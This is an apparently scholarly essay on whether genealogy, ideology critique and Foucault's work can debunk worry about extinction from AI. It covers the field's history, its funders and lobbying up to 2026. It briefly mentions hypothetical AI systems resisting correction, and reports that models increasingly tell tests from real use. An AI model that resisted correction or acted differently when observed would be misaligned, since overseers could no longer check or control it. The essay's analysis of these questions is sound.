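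How much historical evidence a genealogist needs depends on how she uses her story. Queloz, in *Revealing Social Functions through Pragmatic Genealogies*, distinguishes between using it to suggest a possible function, to argue that an actual practice has that function, and to explain why the practice has lasted. A genealogist who only wants to suggest a function can invent freely. Queloz (2024), in *Defending Genealogy as Conceptual Reverse-Engineering*, cites Wittgenstein's remark that one might gradually turn an ellipse into a circle to show how the two are related, without claiming that any real ellipse began as a circle. But someone who says that truthfulness has lasted because it helps people pool information is making a historical claim and needs evidence for it.

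This reply seems good enough for Craig and Williams, who mostly need the claim about function. The story about the chiefs does not refute them either, since a practice can both help people share information and help a chief control them. But this kind of vindication may establish less than it seems to. Craig can show that we need a concept of knowledge, but not that any particular person knows anything. Similarly, it would be easy to show that every community needs people who watch for future dangers. That would explain why we value such people, but the explanation would apply equally to those who predicted disasters that never came.

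### Two histories of the worry about AI

Defenders and critics of AI safety both tell histories of it. Each of the following is short and, as far as it goes, true.

Around 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in a talk in Manchester that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed in *Science* a program that had learned to beat its own author at draughts. He warned that if we give a machine a goal and cannot easily interfere with it afterwards, we had better be sure it is the goal we really want. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided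 that it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Researchers have since built systems that pursue the wrong goal in the way Wiener feared. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made much of modern AI possible, left Google to speak freely about the danger.

The second begins in 1988, when two young men in California founded *Extropy*, a magazine for people who hoped technology would let them live indefinitely and leave the Earth. The teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the extropian mailing list that followed, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build superhuman AI as soon as possible. He then decided that such a machine might be catastrophic, and the institute began to work on the danger instead. Nick Bostrom, who was also on the list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. His 2002 paper on existential risk appeared in a journal that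 had until recently been called the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Investors who had become rich from technology, including Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, gave money to the institute, and a foundation funded by a Facebook founder later became the field's largest donor.

Someone who heard only the first history would probably think the worry was a sober warning from people who understood computers, while someone who heard only the second might think a group of enthusiasts had frightened themselves and then found rich people to pay for it.

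The two stories differ largely because they start in different places, and each could have started elsewhere. In the same talk, Turing referred to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, a satirical novel of 1872 about a country that has destroyed its machines for fear that they would come to rule. A critic could begin there and say that the worry started as a joke. A defender could reply that the extropians inherited the idea from scientists, since Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, which popularized the word "singularity", quotes Good at length.

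Each story also leaves out awkward details. Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that the survival of humanity depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was an enthusiast too, although in notes from 1998 he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". The second history suggests that the extropians believed in the danger because they wanted superhuman machines, but Yudkowsky wanted the machines before he believed in the danger, which is awkward for critics. People who want something to happen may have a motive to think it important, but they do not usually have a motive to conclude that it will kill everyone.

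The histories differ just as much about what kept the worry alive, which was the progress of the machines in the first and a community and its money in the second. For about thirty years after Good's paper, hardly anyone did research on the danger, and the people who eventually organised that research were mostly transhumanists. So the scientists' warnings did not sustain a field by themselves. A defender can reasonably reply that there was little to study when the machines could do so little. But then the institute's founders did not have much evidence in 2000 that superhuman AI was coming, and a critic is entitled to ask why they were so confident.

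### How to choose between them

Much of the AI risk argument came from Turing, Wiener and Good. Wiener's warning is close to the argument's second premise, that nobody can reliably make such systems pursue the intended goals. The organisations and the term "existential risk" came from the extropians. It would be a mistake to use their history to explain why anyone thinks machines might get out of control, because people had that thought decades before the extropians existed.

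Anyone who tells the history of a belief should be willing to choose the starting point for a rival belief in the same way. If they start the history of worry about AI with a mailing list, they should accept a history of reassurance that starts with IBM, which sold computers. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the draughts program, worked there when he published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* in 1960, arguing that machines have no will of their own.

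The causes that matter most are those that sustain the belief now, in the people whose belief is in question. Nietzsche's warning applies almost exactly to the Singularity Institute. It was founded to speed up the creation of superhuman AI, and by 2025 its successor was calling for governments to prevent anyone from building it, so the original purpose is a very poor guide to the present one. Hinton has said that he used to think such systems were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he changed his mind when he saw what recent AI systems could do. If that is accurate, *Extropy* explains little of what he believes, even though he may have heard the argument from people who learned it from its readers. It could explain much more of what a student believes if the student joined a donor-funded reading group and has never looked at the evidence.

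Finally, we can look for facts that would be likely on one history and unlikely on the other. If progress in AI sustains the worry, people with no links to the community should become more worried when systems improve and less worried when progress stalls. If the community and its money sustain it, worry should rise and fall with grant funding, and should be rare among researchers who have neither received a grant nor mixed with people who have. Funding and AI capabilities both grew quickly after about 2015, so the growth in worry since then is weak evidence for either history. A better test would compare researchers who saw the same progress at the same time but whose universities received very different amounts of the money. A long pause in AI progress while the grants continued would be a better test still, though researchers could not arrange it.

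## Ideology critique: beliefs explained by the interests they serve

Grants can sustain a belief just by paying people to think about it. Some critics of AI safety make the stronger claim that worry about extinction has spread because it is useful to the companies that build AI. This is a form of ideology critique, which explains a belief's spread by the social interests it serves and tries to show that the belief misleads those who hold it.

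### Marx and the Frankfurt School

The word "ideology" originally meant a science of ideas. The French philosopher Antoine Destutt de Tracy used it this way around 1800, and he intended the science to teach people to notice when their wishes were distorting their judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025), Karl Marx took notes on Destutt de Tracy's work and came to treat the project as an illusion because it assumed that ideas direct society.

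Marx wrote in *The German Ideology*, an 1840s manuscript he worked on with Friedrich Engels, that "the ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas." He reasoned that the class that owns the means of material production also controls the means of mental production, so people who own neither get most of their ideas from those who do. He added that any class trying to take power has to present its own interest as everyone's. The sociologist Karl Mannheim later applied this kind of explanation to all groups, including Marxists.

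Leiter (2025), in *How Are Ideologies False?*, illustrates Marx's point with the French Revolution. The rising middle class needed peasants and urban workers to fight the monarchy, so it had to persuade them that personal freedoms and property rights would emancipate everyone, but those rights made little difference to people without money or education. Leiter thinks Marx was also concerned that people mistake arrangements they could change for natural or inevitable ones. Thomas Malthus made this mistake when he argued that relief for the poor would only increase the population and so leave them no better off.

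In the twentieth century, the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists that included Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, gave ideology critique a more explicit purpose. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) quotes the philosopher Raymond Geuss as saying that a critical theory provides knowledge "inherently productive of enlightenment and emancipation". Such a theory makes people aware of hidden coercion so that they can work out what their real interests are. Jürgen Habermas, a later member of the school, asked whether people would still accept a form of power as legitimate if they could discuss it freely and openly. If they would not, he thought, their acceptance depends on coercion or fraud.

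### Content, function and origin

Geuss distinguished three ways in which a belief can be ideological: by its content, its function or its origin. Leiter's example, the belief that poor people are merely unfortunate, could be ideological in all three ways. A critic of its content would say that it is false, because political and economic decisions explain most poverty. A critic of its function would say that it protects the people who made those decisions, since nobody is to blame for bad luck. A critic of its origin would say that comfortable people accept it because it spares them guilt, and that they would give it up if they admitted this.

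The criticism of origin is a debunking argument, so the critic has to show that comfortable people would believe in bad luck even if it explained very little. The criticism of function works differently, because a belief can serve someone's interests and still be true. Leiter's example is the COVID-19 vaccines, which made money for drug companies and also prevented a great many deaths. He concludes that a belief is ideological in Marx's sense only if it is false in a way that favours a dominant class at the expense of a much larger one.

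For other critics, a belief need only be misleading to count as ideological. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes police who think that Black motorists are more likely to carry drugs, and who therefore stop more of them and make more arrests. The arrest figures can be accurate and still mislead anyone who takes them as evidence that the police were right. According to Eagleton (1994), in the anthology *Ideology*, Geuss goes further and allows that even a true belief could be ideological because it helps to maintain an unjust power. But a critic who concedes that a belief is true can object only to how people use it, and has given no reason to stop believing it.

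### Why a benefit is not an explanation

In *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science* (London Review of Books), the social theorist Jon Elster complains that many Marxists show that an institution benefits someone and then assume that they have explained why it exists. That does not follow, since rain benefits people who sell umbrellas but does not fall for that reason. Some Marxists, for instance, explain racial and religious divisions by their usefulness to a ruling class seeking to divide and conquer. Elster replies that these divisions sometimes lead workers and capitalists in one region to join forces against those in another, so it is not even clear that the ruling class benefits.

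Elster accepts functional explanations if some mechanism allows the benefit to help produce or preserve the thing that causes it. The mechanism may be deliberate, as when a company pays for research that suits it, or it may work by selection, without anyone planning it. If newspaper owners promote editors whose opinions they like, their newspapers will come to defend them even if every editor is sincere.

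G. A. Cohen thought that a functional explanation could be good even if nobody knew the mechanism. Before Darwin, for example, a naturalist could reasonably have believed that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Elster replied, in a piece Eagleton reprints, that a regular connection between a thing and its benefits might be spurious, and that in practice we need to know the mechanism to rule this out. He doubted that anyone had ever given a functional explanation that met Cohen's own standards. Elster seems right about beliefs, at least, since almost any belief that spreads widely will benefit someone.

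It is also uncertain how much ruling ideas do to prevent resistance. Rosen, in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, describes the theory as an attempt to explain why oppressed or exploited people do not always resist. Fear, poor information and the burdens of protest may be enough to explain this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, poorer people tend to see less of the elite media and to trust experts less, so ruling ideas may mainly persuade the rulers. If warnings about AI are an ideology, we might therefore expect them to influence politicians, donors and engineers most.

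### Longtermism and its donors

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary criticises both the content and the function of longtermism. Longtermists assume that we can measure wellbeing from a detached point of view and compare it across places, species and centuries. Crary argues that we cannot detect injustice this way, because nobody can understand what is wrong with, for example, violence against Indigenous people without knowing the history and social arrangements that produced it. She therefore thinks the calculations that make extinction outweigh almost everything else are empty.

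Crary's functional claim is that longtermism has attracted so much money because it is compatible with the economic arrangements that create the dangers it warns about. She notes that when its leading proponents, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, write about climate change, they discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international pledges, all of which leave the economic system as it is. They also rank AI as the greater danger, although Ord thinks environmental damage could lead to other catastrophes by destabilizing politics. Crary suspects that AI looks more urgent to them because they can address it with the tools they already have. Rich donors can then think of themselves as saving the world instead of as complicit in its injustices. She accepts that many longtermists are sincere, but says this does not excuse the movement.

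Crary's account has a plausible mechanism. A billionaire is less likely to fund research that threatens his fortune, so researchers whose ideas leave it alone will have more money and more students, even if nobody lies. Confirming this would require comparing longtermism with ideas that were as well argued but less comfortable for donors. Crary reports that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX's charitable fund committed 14 million dollars to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, but this does not show why the fund liked his ideas. Some evidence also points the other way. The Future of Life Institute, which the DeepMind investor Jaan Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter in March 2023 asking AI companies to pause.

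Even if Crary is right about everything, she has given a reason to doubt longtermism, which the AI risk argument does not need.

### Warnings about AI as a distraction

Habermas held that anyone who speaks in good faith implies that what she says is true, that she means it, and that it is right by the norms of the people she is addressing. Some critics argue that warnings about extinction from AI fail on all three counts. They say the warnings are false because intelligence belongs to living beings who share a world, and no arrangement of matter could produce it in a machine. They doubt the speakers' sincerity because Sam Altman warns about technology that his company, OpenAI, is building, and because Elon Musk signed the letter asking for a pause while investing in an AI company of his own. On the third count, they object that the warnings rest on Western and longtermist assumptions, and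 they point to the low-paid workers in Kenya who classified data for ChatGPT.

The objection about intelligence does not address the argument for AI risk, which is about what systems can do. A system that could outplan people and resist correction would be dangerous whether or not it understood anything. The objection about sincerity is a good reason not to take Altman's word, but an insincere warning can still be true. These critics also acknowledge that they cannot see the speakers' motives, and that some speakers probably believe what they say.

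El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the existential-risk thesis an "ideological distraction" from surveillance capitalism, the business of making money from data about people's behaviour. He thinks the thesis draws attention and money towards rules for systems that do not exist, lets the largest companies present themselves as the only ones who can keep us safe, and makes the public accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

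Much of El Louadi's case is about content. He argues that no AI system has kept improving itself without human help, and that progress is getting more expensive. Annual research and development spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains on any test with a maximum score must shrink as systems approach it. METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress came a year after El Louadi wrote, and he did say that his data could not rule out a later acceleration.

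El Louadi offers much less evidence for his functional claim. He says the dominant companies gain immunity from antitrust law, but in 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He also criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and notes that it implies a need for moratoriums. Few policies would hurt AI companies more, so the companies' interests can hardly explain why anyone wrote the book, though they might help explain who publicised it.

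Kayser-Bril's (2026) article for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, gives more detail on how the distraction could have worked. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to the evidence on smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks that AI executives avoid regulation in a different way, by talking about future dangers instead of present ones. In March 2023, while politicians negotiating the European Union's AI Act were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, Musk and other executives called for a pause, which none of them observed. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the warning about extinction and, seconds later, praising the companies' voluntary rules. A few months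 after that, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

There are no internal documents like the tobacco industry's about a plan to distract regulators from the harms of AI, and Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. He also points out that even the nuclear industry never advertised the chance of a catastrophe. He means this to show how unusual the AI companies' strategy is, but if the strategy is so profitable, it is unclear why no other dangerous industry has tried it. Perhaps it works only for a product that does not exist yet, because warnings about future systems can make present ones look both impressive and harmless.

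Kayser-Bril says that official documents from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. But this timeline has another explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave politicians a reason of their own to worry.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

Critics combine two ideas about how warnings of extinction help AI companies. Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings help companies avoid binding rules, while El Louadi also thinks they help dominant companies turn regulation to their advantage. The two ideas should be kept apart, because if a critic treats a company's support for regulation and its opposition as equally good proof, no event could count against the critic's claim. Experimenters can test separately whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. The table shows what we would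 expect to see under each idea, and what we would expect if the warnings had spread for other reasons.

| Event | If warnings help companies avoid binding rules | If warnings help leading companies shut out rivals | If warnings spread for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Companies offer them in place of laws | Leading companies ask governments to make them compulsory | Companies offer them because they are cheap |
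| Lobbying | Companies oppose laws on extreme risks too | Leading companies support laws that small rivals cannot afford to obey | Companies oppose costly laws, whether or not they give warnings |
| Licensing | It does not happen | Leading companies seek licences and get them easily | Governments impose it, at a cost to leading companies |
| Bills to ban superintelligence | They are rare, and companies stop giving warnings if bans become a threat | The same | Worried politicians propose them, and companies go on giving warnings |
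| Pauses in training | Companies call for them but carry on | Companies pause only if their rivals have to | Some companies pause at their own expense |

Voluntary commitments fit the idea that companies want to avoid binding rules. Seven American companies made such commitments at the White House in July 2023, and companies signed another set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September 2026. But companies usually prefer promises to laws, so this is weak evidence. Suppose we were 50 per cent confident that the warnings were a way to avoid rules, and thought such commitments 90 per cent likely if they were and 80 per cent likely if they were not. Learning of the commitments should raise our confidence only to 53 per cent. The warnings also did not prevent binding rules in the European Union, which passed its AI Act in 2024 with extra duties for the makers of the most powerful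 general-purpose models.

The leading AI companies' lobbying counts against the idea that they wanted rules that would shut out their rivals. OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. The year before, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but OpenAI and Google both opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

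That companies warned of a danger and then fought a law against it supports Kayser-Bril less than it seems to, because Meta also opposed the bill, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had ridiculed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. If companies that give warnings and companies that mock them lobby in the same way, the cost of the law explains their lobbying better than a strategy based on warnings does.

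Licensing would be the clearest sign that leading companies had used fear to protect their position. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to see top models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July, and OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. So far, the leading companies have lost sales and time because of it. It could still favour them if they learn to satisfy officials and newer companies cannot, so it would be useful to know which companies get their models approved, and how quickly.

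The bills to ban superintelligence are harder to reconcile with either idea. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one that would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law, and a strategy can backfire, so the bill is weak evidence of what executives intended in 2023. It does show that they do not control where the warnings lead. If the warnings lasted only because they were useful, we would expect companies to drop them as bans became more likely. Two months after the bill was introduced, Anthropic had not dropped them.

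On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. None of the executives who signed the 2023 letter did as much. However, the company continued smaller-scale research, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If we think a company that gives warnings for show is half as likely to delay training like this as one that believes them, our confidence that the warnings are for show should fall from 50 per cent to 33 per cent. This modest change would be larger if the pause were longer or its cost clearer.

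The delay is weaker evidence against the version of the claim that relies on selection. Anthropic's leaders might believe their warnings, and the company might still have grown because worried engineers and investors preferred it to its competitors. In that case the warnings would have spread partly because they were good for business, as Crary says of longtermism, without anyone intending to distract the public. We could test this by checking whether companies that gave warnings raised money and recruited staff more easily than equally capable companies that did not. Public events since the open letters of 2023 cannot settle that, but they make a deliberate and successful plan to escape regulation look less likely than it did then.

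### What a confirmed function would leave open

If a court case produced emails in which executives agreed to talk about extinction to keep regulators busy, their word would be worthless as evidence, but we would still have to judge the four premises of the AI risk argument. Insurance companies benefit when people worry about fire, and some of their advertisements probably exaggerate, but a house's risk of burning down depends on things like its wiring.

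The premise most open to ideology critique is that people will probably build AI systems far more capable than themselves, because it is a forecast about what people will choose to do. In September 2023, Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the United Nations that "the starting gun has been fired" on a global race. A company that wants to build such systems benefits if everyone thinks nobody can stop the race. That belief could be the mistake about necessity that Leiter finds in Malthus. It could also confirm itself, as the police's suspicions did, since a government that expects its rivals to build powerful AI has a reason to build it first. A critic who persuaded enough people that they had a choice would make the premise less likely to be true, but she would do so by changing what people do, without finding a fault in the argument.

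## Foucault on power and knowledge, and histories of existential risk

Ideology critics have to show that a belief misleads the people who hold it. The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault, who died in 1984, thought a critic could do useful work without settling whether it does. He asked what a body of knowledge allows people to do and whom it entitles to speak, even when that knowledge might be accurate.

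### Descent and emergence in place of an origin

Foucault adapted his genealogical method from Nietzsche. *Nietzsche, Genealogy, History* (Foucault, 1977), first published in French in 1971, contrasts genealogy with the search for an origin. People who search for an origin assume that a thing had a true nature when it began, and that later events have hidden or spoiled it. Foucault thinks that patient study of old documents usually turns up accidents, errors and quarrels instead. He agrees with Nietzsche, for example, that precise scientific methods came partly from scholars' hatred of one another and their wish to win.

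Foucault wants genealogists to study a thing's descent, meaning its many lines of ancestry, which may have little in common, and its emergence, meaning the conflict in which it appeared. He extends Nietzsche's point about punishment to the rules people make during a conflict, which others can take over and use against whoever made them. Truth and Power's *I am simply a Nietzschean* disputes his reading of Nietzsche's German terms for these ideas, but the method does not depend on that reading.

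Foucault says it is not the genealogist's job to show that the past "continues secretly to animate the present". Critics who trace AI safety back to eugenics might expect his support, but their argument from descent depends on the past doing something very like that.

### How an examination produces knowledge

In *Discipline and Punish*, his history of prisons and other institutions that train people, Foucault (1977) uses the examination to show how power and knowledge can grow together. Hospitals had once been little more than poorhouses run by religious staff. In 1661 the Hôtel-Dieu, a Paris hospital, began to require its physician to visit every day, and in 1771 it appointed a resident doctor to attend patients day and night. Once doctors examined patients constantly, they gained authority over the religious staff. Their control over patients also helped them keep registers, compare cases,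 work out averages and follow epidemics, and what they learned about disease gave them more control.

Schools changed in a similar way. The Brothers of the Christian Schools, a Catholic teaching order, wanted their pupils to sit an examination every day, and by the 1770s a Paris engineering school held sixteen a year. An apprentice's masterpiece showed his guild that he had learned his trade. Constant examinations also showed teachers how pupils differed and how fast they improved, and Foucault thinks the science of teaching began there.

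The French military academy went further and dressed its cadets according to their results. The best class wore silver epaulettes, the "bad" class wore brown wool, and a "shameful" class below that wore sackcloth. Officers could see at a glance how they had judged each cadet, and cadets had a reason to become what the officers wanted.

Foucault calls this combination power-knowledge. An examination turns a person into a "case", someone whom experts can describe, measure against a norm and correct. He concludes that power forbids and hides things but also "produces domains of objects and rituals of truth", meaning that it creates new things to study and accepted ways of finding out about them.

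None of this implies that the doctors were wrong about disease. Fraser (1981), in *Foucault on Modern Power*, explains that Foucault does not ask whether the knowledge he studies is true or warranted. He describes the procedures that produce it, including the rules about which claims people take seriously and who may make them. Fraser finds it unclear whether he is only postponing the question of truth or thinks that no standard of justification holds across different systems of knowledge, though she thinks his writings lean towards relativism. If he is only postponing the question, someone else can answer it. If he is a relativist, his view applies as much to people who are sure that AI is harmless as to people who fear it.

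### Whether Foucault can object to anything

Foucault describes modern institutions in loaded terms such as "domination" and "subjugation", and he urges people to resist. Fraser asks, "Why is struggle preferable to submission?" If he uses "domination" as a military analyst might, only to describe who is winning, he has given no reason to take a side. He might be relying on a new set of values, but she finds none in his work. And if readers dislike his disciplinary institutions because they violate people's dignity and autonomy, then his criticism relies on the liberal values that he treats as instruments of domination.

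She thinks the confusion comes partly from calling too many things power. A scientific journal that refuses papers below its standards constrains people, and so does an interrogator who forces them to talk. Nobody could do science without constraints like the journal's, so a practice is not objectionable merely because it involves power.

Habermas accused Foucault of a performative contradiction, making a claim in a way that undermines it. If claims to truth are only effects of power, then so are the claims in Foucault's history of hospitals, and he has no basis for asking anyone to believe them. Habermas also thought that Foucault, without standards of his own, was left with "arbitrary partisanship".

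In the newest reply, *A minimum of domination*, Freyenhagen (2026) argues that Foucault stated his values openly. In a January 1984 interview, Foucault said that every society has relations of power and that the task is to conduct them with as little domination as possible. By power he meant people's attempts to influence what others do. A student is subject to a professor's power but can contest a mark or complain. Domination is a relationship so fixed that resistance hardly changes it. Foucault's example was marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when a wife could deceive her husband or refuse him sex but could not reverse their positions. Freyenhagen reads the difference between power and domination as one of degree. He adds that people can make a relationship more rigid by accepting it as inevitable, so a history that shows how it could have been otherwise may help to loosen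 it. In *Revising Foucault*, Koopman (2010) similarly argues that Habermas was wrong to think that Foucault simply treated modern power and freedom as opposites.

This shows Fraser which value Foucault relied on, but not why anyone should share it. Freyenhagen thinks critics who demand a foundation have too narrow an idea of criticism. He has a point, because people can reasonably object to slavery without a theory of ethics.

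The reply answers Habermas's point about truth less well. The best answer is probably that a genealogist claims her history is true in the ordinary sense. The Hôtel-Dieu either did or did not appoint a resident doctor in 1771, and anyone can check its records. But if she accepts that evidence can settle that question, she must accept that it might also settle whether an AI system resists correction.

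### How existential risk became a subject

A Foucauldian history of existential risk would begin with how the end of humanity became something people could study. Zimmer's 2025 article *The Power to Kill Life Itself* covers precursors missing from both the scientists' and the transhumanists' versions of the story. In March 1954, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Pacific exploded with almost three times the expected force. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat well outside the danger zone, and radioactive material later turned up in milk and children's teeth on the other side of the world. The next year, Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned that a war with such bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". In 1975, more than a hundred geneticists and lawyers met at Asilomar, in California, to draft safety guidelines for combining the DNA of different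 organisms.

Bostrom's 2002 paper put dangers like these under one heading with AI. Three years later he became director of the Future of Humanity Institute, where people could make a career of studying existential risk. By Foucault's standards, the idea has a mixed descent that includes nuclear physics and genetics as well as the extropians' mailing list.

One common measure of the danger is a probability, which researchers give in surveys and others then average and compare. Another is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company promises to take extra precautions. To find out whether a model has reached it, testers work much like the examiners Foucault described. They give the model tasks, rank it against earlier models and publish a long document about it, which makes it a "case" in Foucault's sense.

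Foucault was interested in the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which guards in a central tower could see into every cell. Because the prisoners could not tell when a guard was looking, they would learn to behave all the time. The *International AI Safety Report* found that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an examiner may have less control over them than the warden would have over his prisoners.

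These measures also affect which dangers get attention. It is easier to test whether a model can help someone make a virus than whether a few companies have too much influence over governments, so people who rely on tests may neglect that influence even if it is just as dangerous.

Officials tend to consult the people who produce the measurements, and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give some examples. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, helped draft SB 1047, the Californian bill on catastrophic risks. In October 2024 the European Commission put Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had warned about AI, in charge of one of the groups writing its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Kenyan workers who classified data for ChatGPT also know something about how companies build AI, but officials are much less likely to consult them.

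If the danger is that a model will cross a threshold, the obvious remedies are tests, tighter security, licences and pauses. Breaking up large companies or giving their workers a say in decisions can seem beside the point, although someone who fears that nobody will stop a dangerous system in time has good reason to care who controls the company that owns it. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) looks for this effect of framing in published texts. It compares a document from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, with one from Gebru's institute and one from accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. It considers how each group makes a particular future seem inevitable and how this shapes the discussion of policy. With only one document per group, the comparison shows how such an argument can work but not how many people it has persuaded.

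It is hard to tell from the measures alone how much institutions shaped them. Fire regulations concentrate on flammable materials because they burn, and regulators may concentrate on capabilities because dangerous AI would need them. A historian who thinks that institutions made the difference should compare countries or periods that had the same evidence about AI but different institutions, and see whether they chose different remedies.

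Foucault's idea that people can take over one another's rules fits recent events rather well. In 2023 the heads of leading AI companies signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Three years later, Sanders and Casar relied on the same danger in a bill that would stop those companies from building their most ambitious product.

### A review of 81 papers

Bareis and colleagues ask questions similar to Foucault's about what writers on existential risk take for granted, though they do not present their work as Foucauldian. On 27 September 2024, they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic research, for papers that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned uncontrollable or "rogue" AI. They found 233 entries, of which 45 were duplicates. They kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading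 the full papers. At least two of the three researchers read each one and recorded its assumptions on a shared coding sheet.

Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with people, often as if the two were rivals. A considerable number also associated loss of control with consciousness or sentience, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire either.

Numerical forecasts were very common. Several papers cited a survey in which experts gave, on average, a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2061, and one argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation look objective and turn their authors into "experts" who seem able to calculate the future.

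They also found that almost no paper discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, infrastructure and politics. Computer scientists and engineers had written most of the papers. One exception was by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow AI down. In another, the author compared an AI beyond human control with the capitalist economy, which he thought already manipulated people better than any person could.

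Bareis and colleagues conclude that these predicted futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. They borrowed the phrase, which means problems that would be nice to have instead of our actual ones. They propose a checklist for readers, which includes asking whether an author treats consciousness as inevitable and whether the author gains from drawing attention to AI.

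Their description of the papers is useful, but their conclusion does not follow from it. They chose peer-reviewed work because they expected it to be more rigorous, while acknowledging that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They also suspect that critics publish outside the databases they searched. The sample may therefore leave out the best arguments on both sides. It also leaves out everything since September 2024, including most of the evidence about AI agents that specialists now discuss. Nor did they code a comparison group. If papers about pandemics or asteroids also depend on rough probabilities and say little about politics, these habits are not specific to papers about AI.

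Their criticisms also differ in how much they affect the AI risk argument. None of its four premises mentions consciousness, so confusion in the papers that rely on it would not make any premise less likely. Leaving out chips and money is a more serious fault, because shortages of either could prevent people from building systems far more capable than themselves. Whether they will has to be settled by evidence about chips and money, and METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by late 2026 suggests that shortages had not yet slowed the company.

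The objection to numerical forecasts is the strongest. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but there is no record of earlier encounters with superhuman machines. People who relied on a survey's percentage therefore have another reason for caution, besides the way its questions were framed.

Accounts of who has influence can also easily lose track of what people believe. Bareis and colleagues say that Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance have helped to bring the existential risk agenda to the centre of American policy, but Andreessen dismisses that agenda.

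### Foucault on the end of the species

Foucault took the possibility of extinction seriously, though someone might use his work to argue that "existential risk" is just a way of talking that gives certain people authority. Zimmer finds only three places where Foucault discussed nuclear weapons, all from the few months of 1976 when he introduced biopolitics, his influential theory of how governments came to manage the births, health and deaths of whole populations.

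In a lecture that March, Foucault described atomic weapons as "the power to kill life itself". He found this paradoxical, because modern states justify their power by protecting life. He also worried that people might build uncontrollable viruses. Two years earlier, he had told an audience in Rio de Janeiro that genetic manipulation had raised fears of an apocalypse for the human species. Zimmer argues, convincingly given the Rio lecture, that Foucault was being literal when he remarked that "the life of the species is wagered on its own political strategies". Readers have often taken the remark as a grand metaphor.

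Foucault's view of experts is also awkward for people who want to use him to dismiss the subject. He distrusted intellectuals who claimed to speak for all humanity, and preferred those who spoke from knowledge of a particular place, such as a prison. But he thought Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, was a special case, because his specialised knowledge concerned a danger to everyone. Oppenheimer could therefore speak as a physicist about the fate of the world. Foucault called people with such powers "absolute savants", a term Zimmer extends to AI researchers.

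Zimmer also suggests that the thought of extinction may explain why Foucault went through a crisis soon afterwards and stopped developing biopolitics. He admits that any explanation is speculative, and that other scholars think Foucault continued the same work under the name "governmentality".

None of this gives defenders of AI safety evidence for their claims. Foucault was not an authority on machines, and by 1976 governments had tested hydrogen bombs and stockpiled about fifty thousand nuclear weapons. An AI researcher resembles Oppenheimer, and has something to say on behalf of all of us, if the systems she works on could kill everyone. If they could not, she is the kind of universal intellectual Foucault distrusted. We cannot use his method to decide which she is, because it sets aside whether she is right.

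### What a Foucauldian history can change

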